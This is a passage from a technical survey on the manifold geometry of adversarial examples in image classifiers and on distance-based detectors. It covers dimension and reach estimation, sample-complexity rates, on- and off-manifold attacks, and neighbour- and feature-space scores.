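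At the reference level, TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 3.1 and the MLE at about 2.2. The estimates barely changed under a full moon and a clear sky, then rose to about 7, 20, and finally between 31 and 36 at the darkest level. The pictures with an estimate of 20 were still mostly intact and had a correlation of 0.88 with the reference pictures. In these pictures, noise had multiplied the estimate by six or more while adding almost nothing that a viewer would call variety.

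Suppose, for example, that a camera adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two photographs of the same scene then lie about 2/255 × √(2 × 3,072) = 0.61 apart. If the noise-free images of two scenes are much closer than this, the distance between their photographs comes mostly from noise, which has components in every direction of the input space.

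Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem, because it brings the noise-free images closer together while the noise stays the same. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise, but curvature then distorts the estimate. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that noise harmed the estimate more on a small sphere than on a large one, since a small sphere curves more sharply. They suggest trying a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and looking for one where the estimate is stable.

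Passing pictures through a network can remove some of the noise. Rueff and colleagues also computed the MLE for their pictures' features in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and it reached only about 25 at the darkest level.

### Estimates from a network's layers

Researchers often estimate the dimension at each layer of a network and find that the estimate rises in the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension can't rise through a Lipschitz layer, and most layers are Lipschitz. Such a layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor L.

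In the proof, the dimension at a point is d if the share of the data within a distance r of it is proportional to r^d as r shrinks to zero. A layer with Lipschitz constant L maps the ball of radius r around a point into a ball of radius Lr around the layer's output for that point, so the new ball holds at least as large a share of the data as the old one. The share therefore can't shrink faster with the radius after the layer than before it, so the layer can't raise the dimension. Standard self-attention, a component of language models, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded.

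The estimates rose anyway, in image classifiers and in three language models that Schulte and Rügamer ran on 10,000 prompts. They also rose within single classes of images, so a mixture of separate manifolds doesn't explain the result. A constant bias can't explain it either, because it wouldn't affect whether the estimates rise or fall.

In the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances 1 and 2 to 11 and 12, the ratio of the distances falls from 2 to 1.09, and the TwoNN estimate from that point rises from 1.4 to 11.5. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the data's variance is spread across directions, and they propose interpreting the estimates as an indication of that evenness.

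The proof concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, whereas estimators use the gaps between actual data points. A long ribbon 0.001 wide looks like a curve if its points are 0.01 apart. If a layer widens the ribbon a hundredfold, the ribbon looks like a surface, though its true dimension is 2 both before and after. The estimate can therefore still help a builder decide how many directions to fit at the scale of the data, but it is a poor way to choose the layer where the data have the fewest true dimensions. For text, the true dimension doesn't help, because the possible prompts form a countable set, so their representations have dimension zero at every layer.

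### Measuring reach

A fit also depends on the manifold's reach. In terms of the flat tangent space Tₚ at each point p, the reach is

τ = inf ‖q − p‖² / (2 · dist(q, Tₚ)),

where "inf" means the lowest value that the ratio approaches over all pairs of different points p and q on the manifold. Aamari and colleagues estimate the reach by computing this ratio for every pair of data points and taking the smallest result. They also proved that the reach always comes from either a bottleneck, where two parts of the manifold lie 2τ apart, or a place where the manifold bends as sharply as a circle of radius τ.

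A single place can therefore determine the reach of the entire manifold. If no data points lie near the sharpest bend, the estimate is too large, and the builder will trust projection further from the manifold than is safe. More data helps only if the bending doesn't change too abruptly from place to place. Aamari and colleagues proved that without a limit on that change, no method is reliable for every manifold, however large the sample, even with the exact tangents.

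Errors in the tangents can make the estimate too small. For two points 0.1 apart on a circle of radius 1, the true distance from one point to the other's tangent is 0.005, and the ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is the true reach. Tilting the tangent by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) can increase that distance to about 0.015, which lowers the ratio to 0.33.

*Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) gives a method whose error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples from a manifold with three derivatives. This is close to the best possible rate, but the paper describes its results as entirely theoretical.

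Koulakis and Seibold made the problem easier by generating images on a dense grid. Each of the three dSprites shapes appears in 16 sizes, 16 orientations and 16 positions along each axis, for a total of 196,608 images. They found the tangent directions at an image by comparing its neighbours on either side along each of the four factors. They could then estimate volume, curvature and reach without guessing which images were neighbours or how many directions there were.

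Even here, reach was difficult to measure. When they made the grid finer, the volume estimates changed little, but the curvature and reach estimates were less stable. On a very fine grid, a shape moves by less than a pixel between neighbouring images, so the differences between those images come partly from how the software draws the shape's edges. They recommend increasing the image resolution along with the grid density.

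They also tracked these quantities through a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder. In the deeper layers, curvature increased and reach decreased, even as the classes moved further apart. A detector built in feature space may therefore separate classes better, but projection will be reliable over a shorter distance relative to the size of the manifold.

### How much data a fit needs

Statisticians measure the difficulty of fitting a manifold by how fast the Hausdorff distance h shrinks as the number of samples n grows. Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012 that if the data have noise perpendicular to the manifold, the best possible method has an error of about n^(−2/(2+d)) on the hardest manifolds, ignoring a logarithmic factor. However, their method is infeasible to compute. For methods that fit a flat patch to each neighbourhood, Koulakis and Seibold use a slower rate of about n^(−1/d), based on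 a bound by Fefferman and colleagues.

Estimation error falls faster with sample size when the manifold is smooth and the data have almost no noise. Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, showed that the best error from n samples is about n^(−k/d) for a d-dimensional manifold with k derivatives. Reaching this rate requires fitting curved patches instead of flat ones.

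Halving an error that shrinks as n^(−a) requires 2^(1/a) times as much data. For the noisy rate, this factor is 2^((2+d)/2), which is 8 for d = 4 and 2,048 for d = 20.

| Rate | Extra data to halve h, d = 4 | Extra data to halve h, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best with noise, n^(−2/(2+d)) | 8 times | 2,048 times |
| Flat patches, n^(−1/d) | 16 times | 1,048,576 times |
| Best without noise, k = 3, n^(−3/d) | 2.5 times | 102 times |

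None of these rates depends on the dimension D of the input space, so doubling an image's resolution doesn't change how fast the error shrinks as data is added. It can still affect how large the error is for a given amount of data. Koulakis and Seibold note that the constants in the bounds of Genovese and colleagues become enormous for realistic values of D.

Estimating tangents and curvature takes more data than estimating the manifold itself. With k = 3 and d = 20, Aamari and Levrard's rates imply that halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data for tangents and about a million times for curvature. They also proved that without a minimum reach, no method can reliably estimate tangents, however smooth the manifold is locally, because two sheets may run so close together that it is impossible to tell from the data which one a point belongs to.

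### Fitting error on images with known geometry

Koulakis and Seibold compared these rates with actual fits. For each of 500 test images, they found the nearest training images (32 when d = 4) and fitted a flat d-dimensional patch to them. The error was the largest distance from any test image to its patch. They repeated this using 1% to 100% of the training images and fitted a curve of the form n^(−a) to the errors. They also trained a β-VAE and measured the largest distance between a test image and its reconstruction.

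| Images and method | d | 2/(2+d) | 1/d | Measured a | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, flat patches | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 4 times |
| dSprites, flat patches | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 13 times |
| dSprites, flat patches | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| dSprites, flat patches | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 23 times |
| COIL-20, flat patches | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 59 times |
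| dSprites, β-VAE | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 | about 550 times |

In every row, the error shrank more slowly than either rate predicts. But on a sphere and a torus it shrank much faster than both rates, with a at 0.91 and 0.82 compared with a prediction of 0.5. The gap between a smooth surface and a flat patch is proportional to the square of the patch's width, so we would expect an exponent near 2/d, which is 1 in this case. The error may shrink more slowly for the images because their manifolds are rougher, since the pixels along a shape's sharp edge change abruptly when the shape moves.

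Using 100 times as many images reduced the autoencoder's error by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 2.8 for the flat patches. A single power law also fit its errors poorly, so the figure of 550 is only a rough guide. Koulakis and Seibold tested one standard configuration with little tuning, and another might do better. But plenty of data alone may not bring an autoencoder close to the theoretical rates.

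### The smallest departure that is sure to be caught

The fitting error h limits how small a change the detector can be certain to catch. Suppose every normal input lies within a distance σ of the true manifold. The fit can shift a score by at most h, so every normal input scores at most σ + h. An unwanted input at distance δ from the true manifold scores at least δ − h. It is certain to score above every normal input only if δ − h > σ + h, or

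δ > σ + 2h.

A threshold between σ + h and δ − h then separates the two without errors.

A circle example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Let the true manifold be the unit circle around the origin and the fit be the same circle shifted 0.05 to the right, so that h = 0.05. A normal input at (−1.1, 0) lies 0.1 from the true circle but 0.15 from the fit. An unwanted input at (1.2, 0) lies 0.2 from the true circle and also 0.15 from the fit. With σ = 0.1, the unwanted input is exactly σ + 2h from the true manifold, yet both inputs get the same score.

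For a 32 by 32 colour image, noise of 2/255 per number has a length of 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.43. Because the noise has so many independent parts, this length hardly varies from image to image, so 0.43 is a reasonable value for σ if noise is the only reason that normal images leave the manifold. A change of 8/255 to every number has a length of about 1.74. If it moves the image that far from the manifold, separation is certain only if

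h < (1.74 − 0.43)/2 ≈ 0.65.

This is equivalent to an error of 3/255 per number, at the point where the fit is worst.

| Fitting error h | Smallest departure sure to be caught | Per number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 2/255 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 3.8/255 |
| 0.65 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 11.2/255 |

In practice, h may have to be smaller still. An attacker usually starts from a photograph that already contains noise, and in the worst case the change cancels some of it. The altered image then lies only 1.30 from the manifold, and h must be below 0.43. If half of the change's squared length is tangent to the manifold, the perpendicular part is only about 1.23 long, and h must be below 0.40 even if the change cancels none of the noise. These figures also assume that the reach is large enough that the change doesn't bring the image closer to another part of the manifold.

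The condition requires measuring h in both directions, but on their image sets, Koulakis and Seibold measured only how far the true images lay from the fit. That distance helps predict false alarms. However, if the fit had an extra piece that resembled no real image, it could still do well on this measure, and a detector using it could accept unwanted inputs.

The detector may still catch an input that fails the condition, since the fit is rarely at its worst near both that input and the highest-scoring normal one. But obtaining the guarantee can take a very large amount of data. Suppose 50,000 training images give a fit with h = 1.3, twice the largest value that allows separation in the simplest case. If d is 20, halving h would take about 100 million images at the best rate for noisy data, and about 52 billion at the rate for flat patches.

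## Checking whether the unwanted inputs lie off the manifold

A detector can only catch inputs that lie off its manifold, however well the manifold fits the data. Ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold in every experiment described here that measured this. But harmless noise leaves the manifold at almost the same angle, and some harmful inputs stay on it.

### Attacks on data with a known manifold

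In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. A program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it to give a 28 by 28 pixel image. Six numbers control the transformation, so for a given letter and typeface the manifold's dimension d is 6, and the pixel space's dimension D is 784.

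They attacked classifiers trained on these images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and stopping as soon as the label changed. They then kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation whose image was closest to the altered one. The search almost always led back to the original image, so the distance from the altered image to the manifold was about equal to the length of the change. The attack had therefore moved the image off the manifold almost at a right angle.

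Handwritten characters gave the same result. Nobody knows their manifold, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it with a flat space through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours. Some attacks obviously leave the manifold, because they change background pixels that never vary in the data.

They also give a theoretical reason why an attack that follows the gradient should leave the manifold at a right angle. Training lowers a classifier's loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. If the loss is equally low everywhere on the manifold near an image, moving in a tangent direction doesn't change it, so the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, has no tangent part. The argument is weaker near images that the classifier almost gets wrong, because the loss there varies along the manifold and the gradient has a tangent part.

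### Attacks confined to tangent or normal directions

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) ran a similar test on images. They trained autoencoders that compress an image to 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They found the tangent directions at an image by changing each of these numbers slightly and decoding the result. They then compared an unrestricted attack with one restricted to normal directions and one restricted to tangent directions. The table gives the average distance from the original image at which each attack succeeded.

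| Data | Unrestricted | Normal only | Tangent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.04 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 |

Removing the tangent directions made almost no difference to the attacker, but without the normal directions the attacker had to move the input about four to six times as far. The changes also looked different. When the target label was "bird", the tangent-only attack recoloured a pictured plane and shortened its wings, while the normal-only attack added faint noise.

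Shamir and colleagues explain this with the dimpled manifold model. Training tests a classifier's decision boundary (the surface where its label changes) only at images, so the network can bend the boundary freely in directions perpendicular to the manifold. According to the model, the boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step through a dimple. When the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts.

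### Random noise leaves the manifold too

Before treating a right-angled departure as a sign of an attack, we need to know how random noise behaves. As with any change in a random direction, a share d/D of its squared length is tangent to the manifold on average. This holds for independent, normally distributed noise of equal strength in every coordinate, because rotating the axes to line up with the manifold doesn't change the noise's statistics. The tangent share is

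d/D = 20/3,072 ≈ 0.65%

for a 20-dimensional manifold of 32 by 32 colour images. It rarely strays far from this, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The normal part has about 99.7% of the noise's length, and the noise leaves at about 85 degrees to the manifold.

Random noise would therefore have given nearly the same results in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues. Its tangent share would be 6/784, or 0.8%, for the typeface images and at most 50/784, or 6.4%, for the handwritten characters. Even at 6.4%, the noise's distance from the manifold would be about 97% of its length.

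Shamir and colleagues made this comparison by dividing the length of each attack by the length of its tangent part. A larger ratio means the attack is closer to perpendicular.

| Data | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for random noise | Tangent-only distance ÷ unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks were less perpendicular than noise. On CIFAR-10 they were slightly more so.

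The last column is close to the first because a classifier's output is nearly linear close to an image, so the distance an attacker must move is inversely proportional to the slope in the permitted directions. If the tangent part of the gradient is 1/5.5 of its full length, an attack confined to tangent directions must go 5.5 times as far as an unrestricted one. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give ratios of 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The large gap between tangent and normal attacks therefore arises mostly because there are so few tangent directions, and it is weak evidence that networks are especially sensitive in normal directions.

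Their low-dimensional experiments are better evidence for such a preference. They trained networks on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a flat sheet inside a cube. A random direction would have, on average, half its squared length along the line or two-thirds in the sheet, but the gradients pointed almost directly away from the data.

### What a distance score can measure

Since direction barely distinguishes attacks from noise in pixel space, a distance score has to rely on size. The average attack on CIFAR-10 in the experiment above had length 0.30, and camera noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 per number has length 0.43. Two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the attack and the noise are at right angles, the attacked photograph lies √(0.43² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.52 from the manifold. With a perfect fit, a distance score could separate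 0.52 from 0.43 if every photograph had the same amount of noise. But an unattacked photograph from a camera with noise of 2.4/255 would also lie about 0.52 from the manifold.

A larger problem is that, in practice, the fitted manifold misses unaltered images too. Stutz and colleagues point out that their measurement can't be used for detection because it starts from the original image. A detector receives only the altered image and has to compare it with the imperfect fit. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images at an average distance of 7.88 from the originals. An attack of length 0.30 at right angles to this error would raise the score only to about 7.886. They also report a mean squared error that implies a distance of about 0.55, but even that is larger than the attack, so the fit can't meet the condition δ > σ + 2h.

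Adversarial inputs may be easier to detect in feature space, because networks respond far more strongly to crafted changes than to noise of the same length. *GeoDetect* (2026) studies models such as CLIP, which converts pictures and captions into embeddings in a shared feature space. In its mathematical model, the best attack multiplies an embedding's component in each direction by λ/(v + λ), where v is the variance of normal embeddings in that direction and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a component with variance 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one with variance 0.01 barely changes. The attacked embedding therefore lies mostly in directions in which normal embeddings vary little. Measurements on a CLIP model agreed with this, but they compared attacked embeddings with clean ones, so a builder still needs to check where inputs with harmless noise fall.

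*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a different reason for a similar expectation. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap. An attack that exploits the overlaps activates features in combinations that natural data don't produce, so it will generally leave the manifold.

### Errors exactly on the manifold

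In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for classifier errors on a manifold with a simple formula. Their data are random points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point comes from.

After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step, so that the altered point never left the manifold and its correct label never changed. They still found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

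High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be this rare and this close. Most of the area of a 500-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction we call north. A cap around the north pole containing 1% of the area begins only about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are a short distance from it. Gilmer and colleagues used an older theorem to show that, among all regions of the same area, a cap is as far from the average point as possible. For any classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

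Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For μ = 1% and D = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, it is still only 0.23.

"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that, on its data set of spheres, nothing about an adversarial example could reveal that someone had tampered with it. But a sphere in 500 dimensions has d = 499 and only one normal direction, whereas photographs are usually assumed to lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. When the training was repeated in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. For MNIST, the paper constructs a region that contains about 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so the shape of the MNIST data doesn't force errors to be that close.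 The sphere experiments prove that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, but give little evidence of how often those for photographs do.

### Attacks that follow a model of the manifold

For real images, an attacker can search for on-manifold errors with a generative model. Stutz and colleagues converted an image to a latent vector, changed that vector until the classifier made a mistake, and decoded it into a new image. They count the new image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable under the true distribution of the data. Otherwise, turning a 5 into a genuine 6 would count as an attack. To preserve the label, they trained a separate generative model for each class.

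The successful changes were meaningful ones, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used generators to attack larger networks. They compared standard training with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

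| Data and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |

Adversarial training protected well against pixel attacks but hardly at all against generator attacks. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger against standard networks, but in this table that holds only for CIFAR-10. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the generator attacks had no limit on how much they could change the pixels. A generator only approximates the manifold, so some of its images may lie off it.

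They therefore tried a second method that limits the size of the change. It moves an image only along the principal components of its class, ranked by how much the training images vary along them. On CIFAR-10, an attack confined to the top 500 components reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500. This need not contradict Shamir and colleagues' finding that tangent directions are much less useful to an attacker. A manifold with about 20 dimensions has only 20 tangent directions at each image, so at least 480 independent directions within the top 500 components are normal to it. There are also more than six times as many normal directions as there are components in the bottom 500. The experiment shows that networks are more sensitive to common kinds of variation than to rare ones, but it doesn't show that the attacks stay on the manifold.

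*NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, towards images on the border between two classes. In plots of image features, the generated images clustered between the real images of the two classes. They look natural but may lie near the manifold rather than on it.

### Why distance can't reveal them

The score of an unwanted input on the manifold reflects only the fitting error at that point, as an ordinary image's score would there. If the fit is perfect, the score is zero and no threshold can catch the input. An attack image made with a generator is even harder to catch if the detector uses the same generator as its model of the manifold, because the image then lies exactly on the fitted surface, whether or not it lies on the true one.

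Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial inputs are generalization errors, or mistakes on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, both the error rate on ordinary test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two rates were closely related for the typeface images and handwritten characters, but less so for pictures of clothing, where their generative models were less accurate. By contrast, the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely depended on the test error.

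Training on more data, or on examples from a good generator, can reduce on-manifold errors by improving the classifier. It probably won't stop pixel attacks, but a detector might help with those.

### How much of the input space a classifier claims

A classifier gives every possible input a label, including the vast majority that resemble no natural image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the region of inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random static and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the class's probability until it reached 90%.

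They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal components. It equals D if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the region's ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a class, the ratio was about 10, and TwoNN gave a dimension of about 20. The gap was wider still on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for the classifier's region and about 20 for the natural images. The region that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as the one it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

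Strictly speaking, any such region has all 3,072 dimensions if the classifier's output varies continuously, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The ratio of 3,060 means that the region also extends about equally far in almost every direction.

To show why this matters, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. Its average squared distance from a random image is about

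(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, since the squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. The second is the distance still left to cover within the ellipsoid's own d directions. For d = 20 and a radius R above 1.83, the result is 3,052/6, or about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, their simulation gives about 50. The formula itself gives only about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

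The model explains the trend better than it explains the size of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74.

They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness to attacks. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and those regions were further from random static. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from the regions usually looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions were recognisable as a dog, a deer or a horse.

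The method itself partly produces the link between dimension and distance. If the region lies close to the static where the search begins, the samples are still almost pure static, which spreads evenly in every direction and so has a participation ratio close to 3,072. The link between dimension and robustness doesn't have this problem, because the robustness figures come from separate attacks on natural images. That link is still only a correlation, though, since adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise the robustness independently.

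In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a short path from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary, then another at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and the boundary was usually close in directions between these 50 too. For networks with standard training, the changes along all 50 were still hard to see. If the manifold has about 20 dimensions near an image, at least 30 independent combinations of the 50 directions are exactly normal to it. Short off-manifold attacks are therefore plentiful, contrary to an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets.

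Nearly everything in a classifier's confident region lies far from natural images, so a manifold detector can reject inputs that the classifier's confidence would not flag, such as static that it confidently classifies as a cat. But the region for the wrong class also passes very close to natural images, inside the tube of inputs that the detector has to accept. In a more robust classifier, that region is farther away, so a pixel attack has to be larger and is easier to detect. This robustness gives less protection against attacks made with a generator, since adversarially trained networks still failed on most of those tested by Xiao and colleagues.

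### Sorting unwanted inputs by position

A builder can sort unwanted inputs into three groups according to where they lie.

| Position | Example | What a distance score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Far off the manifold | Random static that a classifier labels "cat" with 90% confidence | Catch it, even with a rough fit |
| Near the manifold but off it | A CIFAR-10 photograph with a crafted change of length 0.30 | Catch it only if the fit is precise and normal images have little or very uniform noise |
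| On the manifold | A handwritten 8 without its tail that the classifier misreads | Nothing |

The line between near and far depends on the detector, since one whose manifold fits the data better can detect smaller departures. OOD inputs can belong to any of the groups, depending on how similar their source is to that of the training data.

To find out which group matters for a particular system, the builder can score samples of the unwanted inputs without using the originals they came from. The builder should compare these scores with those of ordinary held-out inputs and of ordinary inputs with added random noise of the same magnitude as the attack perturbations. If the attacks score higher than the untouched inputs but no higher than the noisy ones, the detector is measuring noise and will flag a grainy photograph as readily as an attack.

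## Building the score from neighbouring data points

Some detectors store normal examples, look up the ones closest to a new input, and compute a score from them, without a trained model of the manifold.

### Fitting a flat patch to the neighbours

A smooth manifold looks almost flat from close up, so a flat patch through an input's neighbours approximates the manifold there. The score is the input's distance from the patch:

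1. Find the k normal examples nearest to the input x.
2. Compute their mean m and their principal components u₁, u₂, and so on. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how widely the neighbours spread along them.
3. Keep the first d components, where d is the estimated dimension of the manifold. They serve as the tangent directions.
4. Remove the part of x − m that lies along these directions. The length of the remainder is the score.

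In symbols,

s(x)² = ‖x − m‖² − [u₁ · (x − m)]² − … − [u_d · (x − m)]².

Suppose the data lie near a curve in the plane, so d = 1, and an input at (2.4, 2.5) has the three neighbours (1, 2.1), (2, 1.8) and (3, 2.1). Their mean is (2, 2). Their variance is 0.67 horizontally and 0.02 vertically, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is horizontal and the patch is the line at height 2. The input's score is its distance from this line, 0.5, which is well above the neighbours' distances of 0.1 and 0.2.

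The patch extends indefinitely, so the score can miss anomalies that lie on it but far from the data. If the data stop near (3, 2.1), an input at (10, 2) has the same three neighbours and scores zero. A builder can prevent this by also flagging inputs that are unusually far from their nearest neighbour.

Each patch of a d-dimensional manifold must be fitted to more than d + 1 neighbours. With d + 1 or fewer, the patch passes exactly through the points and reproduces their noise, just as a line passes through any two points and a plane through any three. A 20-dimensional manifold needs at least 22 neighbours per patch, and usually several times that many.

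### Choosing the number of neighbours

Using more neighbours averages out noise, but the patch also covers a longer, more curved piece of the manifold. Suppose 628 points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 0.01 apart, and each is moved inward or outward by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. We fit a line to the k points nearest a given position on the circle.

At the middle of the line, noise causes an error of about 0.05/√k. Curvature adds an error of about w²/6, where w is the length of arc covered on each side, because the line runs through the average position of a bent arc.

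| k | Arc on each side | Error from noise | Error from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 36 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.041 |

The combined error is smallest when k, the number of neighbours, is about 32. The best k would be smaller if the manifold bent more tightly and larger if the data were noisier, so no single k suits a manifold whose curvature varies widely.

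Very small neighbourhoods can also give the wrong direction for the patch, which the table doesn't show. With k = 4, the noise is larger than the arc, so the neighbours may spread more across the circle than along it. The first principal component then points away from the circle, and the detector accepts the changes it should flag. Flat patches also need the very large samples described earlier when d is high.

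### Distance from the manifold and attack confidence

Jha, Jang and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds* (2018), identified a low-dimensional manifold in the training data and scored each input by its distance from that manifold. Their method needs no labels or adversarial examples and leaves the classifier unchanged. They focused on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to increase the classifier's loss while keeping the total change within a limit.

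The adversarial examples were further from the manifold than normal inputs, and their distance grew with the attack's confidence, which is roughly how strongly it pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. Jha and colleagues conclude that the examples most likely to cause an error are also the easiest to detect.

However, an attacker who needs only a wrong label can stop as soon as the label changes. More confident attacks also tend to make larger changes, and almost any large change, even a random one, moves an input far from the manifold. The link between distance and confidence might therefore exist mostly because both increase with the size of the change.

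### Moving from pixels to features

Most later methods measure distances between a network's activations instead of between pixels. Pixel distances are a poor guide to small attacks. For example, the autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues reconstructed ordinary CIFAR-10 images with errors far larger than a typical attack. Even when an attack barely changes the pixels, it must move the features in the last hidden layer to succeed, because the network computes the label from them.

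Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) give two more reasons in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They expect deeper layers to unfold each class's manifold into a simpler, flatter shape, and the last hidden layer has a manageable number of dimensions.

In pixel space, an input far from the manifold must score highly if the fit is good. This is not guaranteed in feature space, where such an input can score zero because inputs that are far apart can have the same features. For example, a feature detector that uses only the horizontal coordinate of a point in the plane can't distinguish (0.6, 0.8), which is on the unit circle, from (0.6, 100).

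The classifier ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image to 512 features in its last hidden layer. The network is linear within small regions of the input space, so around almost any image there are at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions in which a small enough step leaves those features unchanged. Such a step is harmless because it doesn't change the label either. Inputs much further away, such as static or pictures from another source, are dangerous when their features match those of normal images.

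The condition δ > σ + 2h therefore no longer guarantees that the detector catches a departure of size δ in pixel space. However, if the network stretches distances by at most a factor L, an input whose features lie a distance s from those of the manifold must be at least s/L from the manifold in pixel space. So a high score is evidence of a real departure, but a low score is not evidence that the input is normal.

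Feature detectors are also tied to one network, so a detector will likely need refitting if its classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained detectors on features from four layers of an image classifier, then moved them to a different classifier. The attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector. Without adaptation, the average AUROC was 0.30, so attacked images usually looked more normal to the detector than clean ones. Adapting the detector to the new features raised the average to 0.88, compared with 0.84 for training a new detector from scratch.

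### Kernel density

Kernel density measures how closely normal examples crowd around an input. Feinman and colleagues compare the input only with training examples of the class that the network assigns to it. If the network labels an altered dog as a cat, the detector asks whether its features lie among those of cats. The score is

s(x) = −ln Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / b²),

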